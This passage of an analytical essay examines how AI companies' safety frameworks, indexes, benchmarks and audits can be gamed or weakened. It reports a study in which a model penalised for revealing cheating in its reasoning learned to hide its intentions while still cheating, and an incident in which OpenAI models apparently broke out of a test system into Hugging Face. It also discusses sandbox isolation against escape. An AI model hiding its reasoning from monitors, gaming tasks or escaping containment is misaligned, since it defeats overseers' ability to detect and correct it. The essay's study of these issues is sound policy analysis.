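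One of the 37 indicators is whether a company filled in the institute's own questionnaire. This is reasonable to encourage because the answers fill gaps in the public record, but it is also about the easiest way for a company to improve its standing.

Over time, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published fuller frameworks, but the first four have also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. These four companies were readier to lengthen their frameworks than to keep their pledges because a longer framework takes some staff time, while a pause could lose a company its position in the market.

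There is a case for dropping the pledges. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that the company could not sensibly bind itself while rivals were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design its original policy, wrote in a passage quoted by Gallagher that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe that Anthropic had given in to it. But a company that must stop if its own test finds a danger is in much the same position as a Chinese city that measured its own air. Weakening the penalty may encourage companies to test more honestly, just as a weaker reward can protect uncounted work in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. It also makes honest results less useful, because the company need not act on them.

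The index has critics. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the reviewers share the institute's worries about advanced AI. Mistral objected that the grading penalises companies that let anyone download their models. Outsiders can examine such a model without relying on a system card, but they still cannot see how the company tested it or decided to release it.

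### Benchmarks and safetywashing

It is not always clear what benchmark scores measure, although they look like the most objective part of the index. Ren and colleagues' *Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with a summary measure of their general ability. Many of the safety scores rose with general ability and with the computing power used in training. A company could therefore train a bigger model for commercial reasons and present the higher score as progress on safety, which the paper calls *safetywashing*.

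A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate strongly with general capability. If more capable models make fewer dangerous mistakes, users benefit whatever the company's motive was. But the score cannot show whether the company did any safety work, and it is little help in judging dangers that grow with capability, such as skill at hacking.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* Of these, 81% tested only risks that the designers had defined in advance, and 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass–fail rates. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between more and less severe harm. A model that does well on these tests may be safe only against the risks they cover, like the cars in Wu's study that protected people of the dummy's size.

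Even for known risks, a pass rate can mislead because users make some requests far more often than others. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of all requests

Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. In a sample of real conversations, self-harm made up 0.05% of requests and sexual content 5.93%. Multiplying each category's failure rate by its share of requests gives about 11 failures per million requests for self-harm and about 9,000 per million for sexual content. The paper prints 1,200 for sexual content, which does not follow from its inputs. The failure rate for sexual content is about seven times that for self-harm on the benchmark, but the estimated frequency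 of failures is about 800 times as high. Neither comparison accounts for severity, and one bad answer about self-harm may do more damage than many about sexual content.

### Hidden shortcuts, an escape and some proofs

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which a visible measure improved for the wrong reason. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble, such as a plan to take a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. During training, the researchers penalised a model when its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to hide its intentions but often went on cheating.

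Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought training had made the model much more honest, but the researchers could still find the cheating in the code it wrote. They advised developers against putting strong pressure on what models write in their reasoning. BP's investigators had a similar worry about incentives at Texas City.

During a safety test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Axios, the models did this autonomously.

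That same month's index had put OpenAI ahead in risk assessment, for its broad range of evaluations and its use of outside testers. The Future of Life Institute had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, and one escape does not prove the grade wrong. The grade was for how much OpenAI tested, and none of the 37 indicators directly covers whether a company's test systems are secure. Reviewers did notice a related weakness, as OpenAI had disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use" of its models.

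The new state laws might not require a company to report such an escape if the break-in hurts nobody. California and New York define a critical safety incident mainly by death, injury or catastrophic damage. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception greatly raises the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it.

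Mathematical proofs about software are much more closely tied to the quality they are meant to show. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reported a proof that the kernel of an operating system, the central program on which all the others rely, meets its specification. A computer checks every step of such a proof, so nobody has to trust the people who produced it. The proof also rules out certain failures, such as crashes from memory errors, for every possible input, whereas a conventional test could only have tried some of them.

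Formal proofs can be counted, and they do show the quality of the software, as long as the reader checks what each one states. The seL4 proof assumes that the hardware works correctly, and it does not rule out a stolen password. If people judged companies by the number of programs they verified, the obvious way to game the figure would be to prove easy properties of simple programs. seL4 is also ordinary software, not an AI model, and nobody knows how to state "this model will not help a terrorist" in a form that a computer could check.

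### More evaluations or better isolation?

Suppose a company has 1,000 hours of specialists' time left before a release. It could run and publish ten more evaluations, or it could make its test systems harder to escape from by closing network connections, removing stored passwords and paying people to look for a way out.

| | Ten more evaluations | Better isolation |
|---|---|---|
| What an outsider can verify | The number of tests and, for a public benchmark and a released model, roughly whether the scores are right | That the company says it has done the work |
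| What stays hidden | Elicitation effort, and any tests the company left out | Whether the isolation works, until it fails in public |
| Who could find out | An auditor with access to the test records | An auditor who may try to break out |

Isolation is hard to judge from results because escapes are rare. If the company runs 200 large tests a year, each with a 0.5% chance of an escape, the chance of at least one escape in a year is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63%. If better isolation cuts the risk to 0.1% per test, the chance falls to 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18%. A careless company therefore still has a 37% chance of a year without escapes, against 82% for a careful one. An outsider who at first thought the company equally likely to be careless or careful would, after one such year, put the chance that it was careful at 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.37), or only 69%.

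A company that has never tested whether its model can help make a pathogen should probably do that before it works on isolating its test systems. A tenth test of any one ability is worth much less, and if the ability is hacking, each extra test in a poorly isolated system gives the model another chance to escape. But companies get far more credit for running the tenth test than for improving isolation, which earns them almost none.

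So there is a clear incentive for effort diversion, but none of the studies described above shows that companies have moved people from engineering to documents and published tests. Stelling, Reed and Staufer and their colleagues rated what companies and testers publish, the Future of Life Institute relied mainly on public information, and Yu and colleagues reviewed the benchmarks. None measured how companies divided their staff time, or whether the division changed when laws and indices began to reward documents.

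Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue from earlier disasters that organisations can come to treat risk management as an end in itself. They see similar conditions in the technology industry, such as constant rush and weak internal controls. This analogy makes diversion plausible but is not direct evidence of it. The two kinds of work can also help each other, because a company has to run an evaluation before it can publish the result, and its engineers may learn something they need to fix. Time sheets or budgets from before and after the Californian law would be much better evidence, if a company allowed researchers to see them.

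### What documents make possible

Defenders of the documents can reply that critics relied on them for nearly all of this criticism. Reviewers needed the published earlier versions to say that four companies had weakened their pledges to pause. OpenAI had named the format it used for a virology test, which allowed Reed and colleagues to show that the test understated o3's progress. Comparing frameworks also makes it harder for a company to dismiss a commitment as impractical, since a rival may already have made it.

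The Midas Project compares what AI companies promise with what they release. In its August 2025 framework, xAI said that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular benchmark. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model meant for programming. In February 2026 OpenAI released a model that it rated as highly capable at hacking. Gallagher argues that, under OpenAI's framework, this rating required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, an ability OpenAI had no robust way to test.

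Both arguments were possible because the companies had published their rules. The public could not have argued this way about the Nimrod safety case. Publication did not settle the arguments, though. Both companies had already released their models, and no independent body was responsible for deciding who was right. Safety documents are most useful when they contain commitments specific enough to be broken, but a company that expects critics to quote its words has a reason to keep them vague.

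### Auditors with inside access

An auditor could check some of what documents leave out. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent experts examine companies with access to confidential records, models and staff. The auditors would look at the whole organisation, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. They would then publish a conclusion without the confidential details, as financial auditors do.

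The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors would have more access and rely less on the company's word. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Findings would expire when the facts behind them changed, since a company can alter a model within days of an audit.

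This would come closer to an independent check than anything in the index. An auditor could read the test records to see how hard the testers had tried, or could try to break out of a test system. But Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". Companies might shop around for a lenient auditor, and an auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to go easy on it. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosing financial ties, requiring waiting periods before people move between auditing and the industry, and having a separate body oversee the auditors. QinetiQ's part in the Nimrod safety case showed that formal independence is not enough.

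The scope of an audit matters as much as who conducts it. Anthropic's older policy provided for outside reviews about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures. Gallagher objects that such an audit is worth little if the company has set itself an easy standard, and wants an independent body to write the standards, as in accounting. A draft of the Californian law, as described by the California State Assembly, would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but only of whether companies were following their own safety protocols. The final law requires companies to describe their approach to using outside assessors, but does not require an audit.
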